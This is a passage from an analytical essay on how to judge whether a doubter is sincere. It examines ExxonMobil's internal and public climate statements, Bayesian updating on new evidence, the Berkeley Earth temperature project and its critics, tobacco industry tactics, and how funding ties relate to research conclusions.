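Supran and Oreskes made the same comparison for the claim that warming is serious, with a weaker result. About 62% of the advertorials that took a position expressed only doubt. But just ten of the peer-reviewed publications discussed the effects of warming, and three of those also expressed only doubt. Supran and Oreskes describe the difference between the four groups as significant, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about 11% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold.

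### Deciding when doubt was reasonable

A scientist who doubted in 1980 that the world was warming was not misleading anybody. Supran and Oreskes therefore exempted doubts about whether warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubts about whether people were causing it in documents from 1995 or earlier. By their reading, the IPCC first reached those conclusions in 1990 and 1995. Taking the cutoff dates from an outside body's reports is sensible because it keeps judges from choosing whatever date makes the actor look worst.

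A 1982 Exxon briefing shows how the filter works. Its writers said that there was no unambiguous evidence that the earth was warming, and that scientists would probably not detect warming before 1995. They also gave a best estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by about 1.3 to 3.1 °C. The filter exempts the first statement because of its date but still counts the estimate as an acknowledgement.

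The filter has a large effect on the internal documents because all but two of them are older than the IPCC's 1990 report. Without it, only 17% of the internal documents that took a position only acknowledge human-caused warming, while 61% are mixed and 22% express only doubt. Exxon's managers were reading memos that called warming likely and then listed the uncertainties, much as climate scientists elsewhere were doing, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that the managers privately thought the question was settled. The advertorials mostly gave readers only the uncertainties, which is a real difference from the memos, but a smaller one than "80% against 12%" suggests.

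The 1995 date is also open to argument. The IPCC's report that year found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, but the IPCC did not attribute most of the warming of the previous fifty years to human activities until 2001. In 1997, when the company ran nine advertorials coded as doubt, someone could have accepted the first finding and sincerely wondered how large the human share was. Moving the second cut-off to 2001 might therefore excuse many of the advertorials from the late 1990s. It would not excuse ExxonMobil for writing in 2004 of gaps in "our current ability to know the extent to which humans are affecting climate". Repeating the comparison with more than one date would show whether the gap depends on the cut-off chosen.

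### ExxonMobil's objections and the authors' reply

ExxonMobil first responded by denying that it had suppressed its climate research. *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, a 2017 article in the Los Angeles Times, called this a straw man. Its two authors had never accused the company of hiding its research, and the company's published papers were a large part of their evidence.

Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development, gave a more specific answer in *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), published in the same journal as the study. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* summarises the main objections: the study mixed up two companies, it used a small and biased selection of advertorials, and a reviewer had found fault with its method. *Reply to Comment* (2020) responds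 to Swarup, and an *Addendum* (2020) to the original study does so at greater length.

The objection about the two companies is a good one. If Exxon's scientists accept a claim in private and Mobil's advertisers question it in public, neither company has contradicted itself. The two were competitors until 1999. According to *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign*, an American Spectator opinion piece defending ExxonMobil, Mobil alone issued 70% of the public statements in the study, while more than 95% of the internal documents were Exxon's.

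Supran and Oreskes answer partly that the study named the company behind each advertorial, and that ExxonMobil inherited moral and legal responsibility for both Exxon and Mobil. This is little help in judging sincerity, because inheriting a company's responsibilities doesn't mean sharing its beliefs. Their evidence from after the merger is stronger, because by then the same company employed the scientists and paid for the advertorials. Between 2000 and 2004, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position expressed doubt.

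They also looked for evidence of what Mobil knew before the merger. In a 1983 status report, Mobil staff noted that doubling carbon dioxide might warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3 °C, and that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. They also mentioned "considerable scientific uncertainty", which was fair at the time. Mobil's foundation later gave $25,000 a year to a climate laboratory at Columbia University. Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that Exxon and Mobil both belonged to an industry task force that monitored and shared climate research between 1979 and 1983. This shows that Mobil had access to the science, but not that its managers accepted it. Stronger evidence comes from a 1995 primer that Mobil helped write for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group. The primer dismissed the contrarians' arguments against the standard account of greenhouse warming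 as unconvincing. Two years later, Mobil was telling newspaper readers that nobody knew what role greenhouse gases played.

Swarup's second objection was that the study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials, and that the environmental group Greenpeace had picked them. The authors replied that very few of the company's advertorials dealt with climate change. They also ran a much wider search, which found 1,448 advertisements, and coded the relevant ones. For 1989 to 2004, this raised the number of advertorials that took a position from 26 to 39. The share expressing doubt fell from 81% to 72%, and the share acknowledging human-caused warming rose from 12% to 21%.

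The wider search strengthened Supran and Oreskes's conclusion, as they say, because the gap persisted in a better sample. But it also showed that Swarup had a point, because Greenpeace's collection seems to have overrepresented the damaging advertorials. Subtracting the old totals from the new ones suggests that only about 7 of the 13 added advertorials expressed doubt and about 5 acknowledged human-caused warming. These numbers are approximate because Supran and Oreskes recoded a few documents.

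The reviewer was Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor whom ExxonMobil had hired. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* reports her criticisms. She objected that the investigators did the coding themselves, when content analysts are supposed to use coders who don't know what the study is trying to find. She also pointed out that two years earlier Oreskes had tweeted that "of course" Exxon had deliberately misled the public. Finally, she argued that content analysis can't show how a statement affects its readers.

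Supran and Oreskes point out that ExxonMobil paid for this review to defend itself in court, that no peer-reviewed journal has published it, and that Swarup didn't disclose the payment. These are reasons not to accept Neuendorf's claims on trust, but they don't answer the criticism, which anyone can check. The coders were not blind. The study does show that the company told different audiences different things, but "misled the public" also implies that readers believed the advertorials, which the coding alone can't establish.

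It is unclear how much the lack of blinding matters. Supran and Oreskes published quotations to support the label they gave each document, so a critic could recode them, and they say that Swarup doesn't challenge any of their findings about the 187 documents. Shared bias is also more likely to affect borderline cases than to turn 12% into 80%. Their follow-up, *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), used software to compare the vocabulary of 180 documents, which leaves less to a coder's judgement. It again found that the company had stressed some terms and topics in public and avoided others. The best remedy would be for independent coders to recode the documents with the company's name removed.

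### How accurate the company's projections were

ExxonMobil's scientists also made or reported forecasts of future temperatures, which can now be compared with what happened. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined every forecast they could find in the company's internal memos and peer-reviewed papers from 1977 to 2003. They found 16. The company's scientists had produced 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from other researchers.

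A projection counted as accurate if the difference between the predicted and observed rates of warming was no larger than their combined uncertainty could explain. By this test, 10 of the 16 projections were accurate, or 63%. When each graph or table is counted once, 10 of 12 were accurate, or 83%. The average projected warming was 0.20 °C per decade, about the same as independent scientists were predicting.

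Vague forecasts pass this test more easily than precise ones, and both of the graphs or tables that failed had no error bars. The researchers therefore also scored how closely each projection followed the observed temperatures, with 100% for a perfect match and 0% for one no better than a forecast of no change. The company's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

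In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran calls the result "the nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's claim that it has been falsely accused. That overstates what accuracy can show about sincerity. Nobody in 1982 could know whether a forecast for 2019 would be right, and a scientist can make a good forecast while seriously doubting it. Better evidence is how the company's scientists judged their forecasts at the time. In 1982 they wrote that their results agreed with the scientific consensus and were subject to the same uncertainties. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientific understanding was not yet sufficient "to make reasonable predictions". By then the company had been reporting predictions for more than twenty years and could have checked the early ones against measured temperatures.

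### Innocent reasons for inconsistency

An organisation's statements can differ between audiences without anyone being dishonest. The ExxonMobil documents illustrate five ways in which this can happen.

Different people wrote the papers and the advertorials. One scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-authored 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications, so comparing the two sets largely means comparing Kheshgi with the public affairs department. Because so many of the papers share an author, the documents are not independent of one another, and the extremely small probabilities calculated for some of the gaps overstate the strength of the evidence.

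Only 4 of the 20 internal documents that take a position come from the years of the original advertorials, and people may change their minds between a memo in 1982 and an advertisement in 1997. But the evidence for human-caused warming was getting stronger, so an honest change of mind would more likely have been toward accepting it. The peer-reviewed publications run from 1982 to 2014, so they can be compared with advertorials from the same year.

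An advertisement has less room for detail than a memo. But scientists simplifying for the public usually drop the caveats, which makes them sound more certain, whereas the advertorials tended to keep the caveats and leave out the finding. Many were also arguments against climate policy, particularly the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit emissions. Advocates choose whatever helps their case, so their one-sidedness is weaker evidence of bad faith than a false statement would be.

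A company's public statements may differ from its internal research because its public affairs staff are sincerely more sceptical than its scientists. A written plan to present the science differently would count against this explanation. Exxon had a communications strategy in 1988 and 1989 that aimed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". But the science was still quite uncertain in 1988, so following the strategy then is weaker evidence of manufactured doubt than still following it in 2004.

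Released internal files can exaggerate how often a company acknowledged a harm, because whoever releases them chooses which ones, and journalists naturally look for admissions. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a company's 100 memos acknowledge a harm, and a journalist publishes 80% of those but only 20% of the others. The public then sees 40 memos that acknowledge the harm and 10 that don't, and concludes that the company acknowledged it 80% of the time. ExxonMobil could have corrected a skewed selection by releasing more files. The company had posted 22 of the 32 internal documents in the study, but InsideClimate News had also published at least 18 of those. This counts slightly against the company, although a firm under investigation has other reasons not to release files.

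The studies also lack a comparison group. Nobody has coded an honest organisation's memos, papers and advertisements in the same way, so it is unclear how large a gap between audiences is normal. A gap of a few percentage points would mean very little. The observed gap of about seventy points is hard to attribute to ordinary sloppiness, and it persists when the authors use a fuller set of advertisements and look only at the years after the merger.

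### When there are no internal documents

Most people judging a company's statements will never see its memos, but they can make much of this comparison without them. The peer-reviewed papers and the advertorials were public, and anyone with access to a good library could have compared them in 2004. Supran and Oreskes also list material they left out, including speeches, television advertisements, patents, shareholder reports, and statements by lobby groups and think tanks that the company funded.

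Kheshgi helped write the IPCC's 2001 summary for policymakers, which reported stronger evidence that people had caused most of the recent warming. In a 2002 speech, Raymond said that "we in ExxonMobil" did not believe that science had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming. The two statements address nearly the same claim. Kheshgi was writing as one of many IPCC authors and not for the company, but Raymond claimed to speak for everyone there.

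Some apparent contradictions are less clear. Supran and Oreskes contrast a 2004 ExxonMobil paper, which states that carbon dioxide from human activities contributes to the warming influence on the climate, with an advertorial from the same year about how hard it was to measure the human role in recent climate change. A careful reader could accept both, because the paper is about how carbon dioxide acts on the climate and the advertorial is about how much of the observed change it explains.

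A statement deserves more weight when the speaker could face serious consequences for getting it wrong. Companies can be sued if they mislead investors, and witnesses who lie to Congress can be prosecuted. However, lawyers list every risk they can think of in investor documents, so a harm mentioned there may reflect legal caution more than belief.

ExxonMobil has used this check against its own accusers. In 2017 San Mateo County in California sued the company and other energy firms, claiming that it faced a 93% chance of a "devastating" flood before 2050. Legal Newsline reports that when the county sold bonds in 2014 and 2016, it told investors it was "unable to predict" whether sea-level rise or flooding would occur. A probability isn't a definite prediction, and the county may have learned more by 2017. Still, it sounded more certain when seeking damages than when borrowing money, which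 is a reason to check the flood estimate against a source other than its lawsuit.

Comparing a company's words with its business is different from comparing what it tells different audiences. *About ExxonMobil*, by the environmental law group ClientEarth, contrasts the company's advertisements and stated support for the Paris climate agreement with operations that remain mostly in fossil fuels. This gap is a reason to question the company's commitment to cutting emissions. It provides little evidence about whether the company sincerely doubts the science, since a firm can fully accept that its product does harm and still sell it.

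Consistent public statements are only weak evidence of sincerity. Rex Tillerson, Raymond's successor, told Congress in 2010 that no available climate model was "competent" and said much the same to shareholders in 2013. He may have believed it, but a company with a disciplined press office can repeat one message to every outside audience, as the tobacco companies did for more than forty years.

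## Checking whether claims change as evidence arrives

When the evidence isn't changing, a sincere doubter and a disciplined press office can say the same thing for years. New results make it easier to tell them apart, because a sincere doubter would give up the doubt if the evidence changed. An outsider can therefore learn something by following a doubter's statements over several years, but needs some idea of how much the new evidence should change an honest person's view.

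### How much a study should move a doubter

The standard rule for changing one's mind is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a chemical is harmful. The odds of harm are then 20 to 80, or 1/4. A study now reports harm. Studies like this one, suppose, report harm 80% of the time when a chemical is harmful and 20% of the time when it isn't. Dividing 80 by 20 gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which means that the finding is four times more probable if the chemical is harmful than if it is harmless. The rule is:

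new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

So the odds become 1/4 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%. A second such study raises the odds to 4, or 80%. The second study counts in full only if it is independent of the first. If both teams used the same faulty instrument, the second result adds very little.

The first study could also have found no harm. That result has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or 1/4, and would have lowered the probability from 20% to about 6%. Before the study, the doubter should expect a 32% chance (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) of a report of harm, which would raise the probability to 50%, and a 68% chance of a report of no harm, which would lower it to about 6%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is exactly 20%, which is where the doubter started.

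A person who expects the next study to raise their estimate should have raised it already. Likewise, anyone who would find a negative result reassuring should find a positive one worrying. If no result could change a doubter's estimate at all, then either the studies are worthless as evidence or the doubt doesn't depend on evidence. A doubter who thinks the studies are worthless should be able to explain why.

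Honest people can still change their minds at very different speeds. Someone who starts at 1% reaches 4% after one study with a ratio of 4, and 14% after a second. Someone who starts at 20% but thinks the study was poor, and gives it a ratio of 1.5, moves to 27%. A small reaction to one study therefore reveals little about sincerity. But the person who started at 1% would pass 90% after five independent studies with a ratio of 4, so a long run of good studies should move almost anybody.

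### Recording what would count

Few doubters publish their probabilities. An outsider can follow their words instead:

1. Find a statement in which the doubter says what evidence is missing, or what result would be convincing. Copy the exact words and the date.
2. Note when evidence of that kind arrived.
3. Find what the doubter said next about the same claim.

Many doubters never say what would change their minds, but most complain about a particular gap in the evidence, which implies that filling it would matter. Checking whether their claims change once the gap is filled resembles applying Longino's rule that dissenters must take criticism into account, except that here the doubter has chosen which evidence is needed.

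A doubter may concede that new evidence has answered the objection, or may refine the claim by giving up part of it and defending the rest. For instance, "the thermometer records are unreliable" might become "the records are sound, but the cause of the warming is unclear". A doubter can also raise the evidential threshold by keeping the original claim and asking for more evidence than before.

Refining a claim and raising the threshold are easy to confuse because the speaker still has doubts after doing either, but someone who refines a claim concedes that part of the original was wrong. Raising the threshold can also be honest. The doubter may have found a real flaw in the study, or learned that a mistake would do more damage than people thought, and Miller's condition on thresholds allows for that kind of adjustment. It helps to ask whether the doubter would have demanded the same of a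 welcome result.

Raising the threshold for accepting a claim can greatly increase the evidence needed. Suppose a regulator's critic agrees to accept that a chemical is harmful at a probability of 80%, and two studies raise the probability to that level. If the critic then asks for 95%, researchers need further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of almost 5. For 99%, they need a ratio of about 25. They can never reach certainty this way, because multiplying the odds by finite numbers never makes them infinite.

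### Richard Muller and the thermometers

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had specific, testable doubts about global warming, and he founded the Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature project with his daughter Elizabeth to investigate them. He described the main ones in his March 2011 congressional testimony, *Statement to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology* (Muller, 2011). Earlier research groups had used only 12% to 22% of the roughly 39,000 available weather stations, and critics suspected them of choosing stations that had warmed unusually fast. Many American stations stood in parking lots or near buildings or heat sources. Some city stations were warming faster than those in the countryside. When a station had moved, researchers sometimes corrected its record by hand, which made their work hard to replicate.

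The project had by then received $623,087, including $150,000 from its largest private donor, the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation. Koch's company refines oil, so someone who judged the project by that grant alone might have expected it to find less warming than others had.

Muller gave the committee some early results. His team had picked about 2% of the stations at random, which rules out a biased choice, and found that the land had warmed by about 0.7 °C since 1957, very close to what the earlier groups had reported. The poor American stations didn't show more warming than the good ones. Muller said that some of the most worrying biases were "less of a problem than I had previously thought". He also warned that the team had not yet corrected for many known biases, and that its results might still disagree with those of the earlier groups once it did.

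In October 2011, Richard Muller's Berkeley Earth team reported that the land had warmed by about 1 °C since the mid-1950s, but said it had not assessed how much of this people had caused. In June 2012, Muller told an interviewer in KQED's *Richard Muller* (2012) that the work on the human contribution was unfinished, though he expected to agree with the IPCC. A month later, he announced in the New York Times that humans were "almost entirely the cause".

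That article, *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (Muller, 2012), goes through the original doubts one at a time. The team had used nearly all the stations, repeated the analysis with rural stations only, separated good stations from poor ones, and automated the adjustments. None of this changed the result much. To look for a cause, the team compared the rise in temperature with simple mathematical curves, solar activity, world population and carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide matched best, and the temperatures showed no visible trace of the sunspot record. Muller kept the doubts the project had not tested, such as whether global warming was responsible for Hurricane Katrina. He also wrote that a rival explanation would have to match the data at least as well as carbon dioxide did, so other sceptics could see what might change his mind again.

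Muller's record looks roughly as a sincere doubter's should. He gave up each objection after a measurement addressed it, and he dropped his doubts about the thermometers well before he took a firm position on the cause of the warming.

It is less clear how much Muller changed his mind. The article describes a "total turnaround" from doubting "the very existence of global warming". But in June he had told KQED, "I didn't really change my mind", explaining that he had reached a conclusion he hadn't been sure of before. Earth Island Journal reports that he said he had never denied the warming, only doubted the studies. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Global Warming 'Skeptic' Never Really Was* points to a 2008 interview in which he had already named humans as a cause. A converted sceptic makes a better news story than a scientist who mostly agreed all along, so anyone judging sincerity should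 be wary of conversion stories, including those people tell about themselves. Muller's specific complaints about the weather stations are better evidence, because he made them on the record before the full results were available.

Muller's conclusion about the cause also went further than his evidence. In 2007 the IPCC had attributed most of the previous fifty years' warming to people. Muller attributed essentially all the warming of the past 250 years to them, largely because two curves had a similar shape, though he conceded that this didn't prove causation. His willingness to change his mind is a sign of sincerity, but it doesn't show that he changed it by the right amount.

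### A promise to accept the result

The case of the blogger Anthony Watts is a more direct test of the procedure, because he said beforehand what he would accept. Watts had long argued that poorly placed stations distorted the temperature record. He visited the Berkeley team and helped choose stations. In March 2011 he promised to accept "whatever result they produce, even if it proves my premise wrong", according to Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming* (2011).

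After Muller's testimony, Watts highlighted a government scientist's complaint that the project had compromised itself by seeking publicity before peer review. When fuller results came out in October, he called the paper on station quality "fatally flawed". According to Ashley Thorne's *Independent Scientists Publish Pre-Peer Review Findings, Say "Global Warming is Real"*, Watts thought the comparison with his own work was invalid because the paper covered sixty years and his work covered thirty. He admitted that people would hold his promise against him, but said he had made it when he expected the team to follow the normal scientific process. He added that sceptics did not dispute that warming was happening, but questioned its size and causes.

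Watts's objections are partly reasonable. Peer review catches mistakes, and anyone can check the objection about time periods by calculating the trend for thirty years. But his promise covered "whatever result" the team produced, with no condition about peer review or time periods. His remark about the size of the warming doesn't help him much either, since badly placed stations were supposed to have exaggerated that size, and the team had measured it. On balance, his response looks more like raising the threshold than refining the claim.

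This doesn't show that Watts was insincere. People often make generous promises when they expect to win, then look harder for faults in a result they dislike. The team met one of his demands in January 2013, when it published its main temperature results after peer review. But Pidcock (2013), in *The BEST study is finally peer reviewed*, notes that they appeared in the first issue of a new journal. Someone following the procedure would record that date and compare what Watts said before and after it.

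### Forty years of the same answer

The tobacco companies never named a result that would satisfy them, but their 1954 advertisement gave reasons for doubt, including that the authorities did not agree on what caused lung cancer. In 1964 a committee of experts advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. An honest sceptic who had relied on that reason would then have had to concede the point or explain why the authorities' views no longer mattered.

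The companies kept saying that the question was open. As late as 1994, the chief executive of the tobacco company Lorillard told a congressional committee that he did not believe that smoking caused cancer. Epidemiologists had published far more than five studies by then, so even a sceptic who put the probability at 1% in 1954 should have come to think it likely long before.

The companies may also have refused to concede because they feared lawsuits, since an admission would have helped smokers who were suing. That would make their behaviour easier to understand, but not their statements more informative. If a company's lawyers would have it call the link unproven whether or not smoking caused cancer, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change listeners' odds.

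### Tests that stop too early

A doubter can also avoid unwelcome evidence by running a test that is unlikely to produce any. The modified-corn experiment that Miller describes seems to be an example, because the researcher stopped recording after seven days and nearly all the ladybirds in an earlier test had died by the eighth. A seven-day test will record very few deaths whether the corn is harmless or kills ladybirds on the eighth day. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the result shouldn't reassure anybody, however many ladybirds the researcher used.

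Miller attributes the first experiment on the corn to an industry researcher. Non-GMO Report, a publication critical of genetically modified crops, gives a different account in its summary *Journal article says suppressed study found GM corn killed ladybugs*. It says that university scientists did the experiment at the request of the corn's developer, Pioneer Hi-Bred. One of the scientists, who remained anonymous, said that Pioneer had forbidden them to publicise the deaths. A Pioneer scientist replied that the corn the company eventually sold had a different genetic construct from the corn that killed the ladybirds.

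In *Biopesticides Registration Action Document* (2010), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes the tests behind its approval of corn containing the same two toxins. In one, ladybird larvae ate purified toxin for seven days, at about ten times the concentration they would meet in pollen. The toxin didn't increase deaths, but it reduced the larvae's growth by 80%. This may be the seven-day experiment that Miller criticises, although the EPA's description doesn't mention the earlier deaths. In another test, larvae ate a diet that was half pollen from the modified corn for 14 days, and the researchers found no significant effect on deaths, development or adult weight. The EPA concluded that the toxin harms ladybirds at high doses but that the corn was unlikely to harm them in a field.

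A seven-day count of deaths would have been a poor basis for calling the corn safe. But the test also recorded a warning sign, an 80% loss of growth, and the 14-day test used a realistic dose and ran long enough to catch deaths on the eighth day. Readers who know only about the early stop will probably think worse of the company than the full set of tests justifies. The anonymous scientist also called Pioneer's data flawed, and the ban on publicity made it harder for outsiders to find out who was right.

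Before accusing a researcher of designing a test to fail, a judge should check whether another available test could have detected the harm. It also matters whether the researcher knew about the earlier result, because someone who had never heard of the deaths on the eighth day may have chosen a seven-day test for convenience.

### Stubborn dissenters who were right

The main objection to this check is that some scientists have refused to give way for years and turned out to be right. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in an aluminium alloy with a symmetry that, according to the textbooks, no crystal could have. Many crystallographers thought he was looking at several ordinary crystals grown together. The most prominent of them was Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes. Barry Marshall's claim about bacteria and ulcers met similar resistance. A judge who counted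 only concessions would have concluded that no evidence could change Shechtman's or Marshall's mind.

But following the evidence can mean staying in a minority. Experts' disbelief is some evidence against a claim, though it counts for less if they haven't examined the new observations. Whether the dissenters kept producing new tests is more revealing, and both of these men did. Shechtman checked his samples for crystals grown together and found none. Other laboratories reproduced his pattern, and a few years later X-ray images of larger samples convinced most of the remaining doubters.

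Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach. He didn't get an ulcer, so a large part of his claim remained untested. He and his colleagues then ran a trial with ulcer patients and found that ulcers came back much less often in those whose bacteria had disappeared. If the ulcers had come back just as often, the trial would have been strong evidence against his claim.

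New studies are a good sign only if their results could have gone against the people who ran or paid for them. That matters more than the number of studies, because the tobacco companies also paid for a great deal of research as part of their strategy to create doubt.

The reply works less well early in a dispute, when a dissenter has had little time to test anything. Someone assessing Marshall in 1983 could not have known whether the trials would follow, and should have suspended judgement about him.

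People who don't change their position as evidence arrives aren't always insincere. Pauling rejected Shechtman's crystals until he died in 1994, and kept proposing new ways to explain the patterns with ordinary crystals. He was wrong, but he seems to have been sincere. A scientist defending a lifetime's understanding of crystals can easily be that stubborn. Several large companies, with their own laboratories and several generations of managers, are much less likely to all sincerely reject the evidence for forty years. An unchanging position is therefore stronger evidence of insincerity in an organisation than in an individual, especially when the organisation's own scientists had accepted the evidence.

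## Tracing funding and interests

Reporters and opponents often look first at who funds a doubter, because finding out may take only an afternoon, while following the doubter's claims can take years. But funding is easy to misread. Richard Muller's team received a grant from the Koch foundation and went on to confirm that the planet was warming.

### Listing the ties

A judge should start by listing every tie between the speaker and anyone who would gain or lose from the answer:

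- Direct grants, which pay for a particular study.
- Employment by an affected company or its trade association.
- Equity, meaning shares or options whose value depends on the answer.
- Consulting fees, including fees for testifying in court.
- Unrestricted gifts to a laboratory, university or think tank. These come with no project, but the donor can stop giving.
- Money that arrives through a front group, an organisation that looks independent but that an interested party set up or pays for.

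For each tie, the judge then notes when it began, which conclusion it favours, and whether the speaker disclosed it.

Working out which conclusion a funding tie favours takes some care. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, Daniele Mandrioli, Cristin Kearns and Lisa Bero compared 31 reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. All four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, and all four funded by competing industries reached unfavourable ones. Someone who labelled all eight "industry funded" would count 4 favourable conclusions out of 8, against 15 out of 23 for the other reviews, and might conclude that industry money made reviewers harsher.

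The same reviews show why anyone judging a study should list its authors' ties as well as its sponsor. Of the 22 reviews whose authors had a financial conflict of interest involving the food industry, 18 were favourable, compared with only 1 of the 9 whose authors had none. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero's *Correction* (2020) changed the second figure from a mistyped 4 of 9. In 13 of the 31 reviews, the authors had not disclosed their conflicts.

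Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers interpret research but doesn't stop the conflict from shaping it, as the epidemiologist David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, points out in American Educator's *Mercenary Science* (2021). Failing to disclose funding is weak evidence of bad faith where it is common. Three quarters of the reviews of passive smoking published between 1980 and 1995 didn't disclose their funding, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998).

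A tie is more telling when someone has tried to hide it. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes a study of smoking among Japanese couples. The published article acknowledged money from "several companies of the tobacco industry", and its only named author was an industry consultant, P. N. Lee. Readers could not tell from it that a tobacco law firm had managed the project or that an industry scientist had supervised it. One of the original Japanese investigators later reported that the article left out data that changed its conclusion. So even when a paper names its funder, anyone judging it should try to find out who designed the study, who held the data and who decided what to publish.

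### How well funding predicts conclusions

For *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on passive smoking, which means breathing other people's smoke. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what the study was testing. Barnes and Bero then separated reviewers who had taken tobacco money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities from those with no known tie. Of the 31 reviews by affiliated authors, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Of the other 75, only 10 (13%) did.

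Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion (94% divided by 13%), a figure called the risk ratio. Barnes and Bero reported an odds ratio instead. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. They were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, so the odds ratio was about 94. Adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status lowered it to 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values that fit the data) of 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is so wide because only two affiliated reviews reached a different conclusion.

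The BMJ said that affiliated authors were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. That can't be right, because 13% of unaffiliated authors found no harm, and 88 times 13% is far more than 100%. The 88 is an odds ratio, which can be much larger than the risk ratio when an outcome is common. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio is 2.9, but the risk ratio is only about 1.15.

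The passive smoking figures also show how weak a funded opinion can be as evidence. Passive smoking causes disease, yet affiliated authors found "no harm" 94% of the time. If it had been harmless, they could have found "no harm" at most 100% of the time. A "no harm" review from one of them therefore had a likelihood ratio of at most 100/94, or about 1.06, and a reader could almost have ignored it. The same conclusion from an unaffiliated author could have had a ratio as high as 7.5. The two affiliated reviews that found harm deserved extra attention because their authors were going against the industry's interest.

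Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, looked for the same pattern in research on sugary drinks and weight gain. They found 17 systematic reviews, which search the literature by stated rules, and counted 18 conclusions because one review came to different answers for adults and children. Two researchers who didn't know about the authors' funding classified the conclusions and agreed on 93% of them. Five of the six conclusions from reviews with food industry ties reported no clear link between the drinks and weight gain, compared with two of the other 12. The risk ratio is 5, although with so few reviews the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 19.

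Four of those five reviews called the evidence inconclusive or unreliable, and just one found that the association was near zero. The funding was therefore associated more with expressions of doubt than with claims that the drinks were harmless. The sixth review with a tie favoured cutting down on drinks that contain calories, but its funder, the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, had no obvious reason to defend sugar.

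A gap between the conclusions of industry-funded reviews and other reviews doesn't show which group is biased. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues concede that independent researchers may have prejudices too, but reply that the two largest and best trials in children support the link between sugary drinks and weight gain. The trial results are a better argument than the funding comparison.

Funding has a smaller effect on trials of drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, reviewed 75 papers that compared sponsored studies with independent ones. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If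 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

The difference from tobacco is partly arithmetic, because if 80% of independent studies are already favourable, a risk ratio can't exceed 1.25. A review article also leaves more to its author's judgement than a trial with a fixed plan. A drug company's trial still provides a good deal of information, so it doesn't warrant the distrust that the tobacco figures suggest for a tobacco consultant's review.

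### How sound studies come to favour the sponsor

Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other trials on most of the standard checks of how a trial is run, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. The sponsor's influence must therefore come mostly through things these checks don't cover.

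Funders can influence research through the choice of question. In 1988 three American tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Outside scientists reviewed most of its projects, and 70% of those dealt with pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Company executives chose a smaller set themselves. Bero reports that almost two thirds of that set concerned second-hand smoke, but most of those projects measured people's exposure to smoke rather than its effects on their health. A scientist could do any of this work honestly without studying the question the companies wanted to avoid.

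A sponsor can also choose a weak comparator (the treatment its product is tested against). A new drug will look better against a placebo or a low dose of a rival than against the best existing treatment. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, an earlier review of drug studies, lists unsuitable comparators and unpublished results as likely explanations for the advantage of sponsored products. The choice of outcome matters too, because a drug may improve a laboratory measurement without helping anyone live longer.

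Withholding trials can mislead readers even when every published trial is accurate. If a company runs ten trials of a drug that is no better than its rival, five might favour the drug by chance. If the company publishes those five and only one of the others, the drug looks better in five of the six published trials. Tobacco companies did something similar with laboratory research. Philip Morris bought a German research institute in 1970 and withheld the institute's evidence that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but the institute published a study suggesting that green tea was associated with lung cancer.

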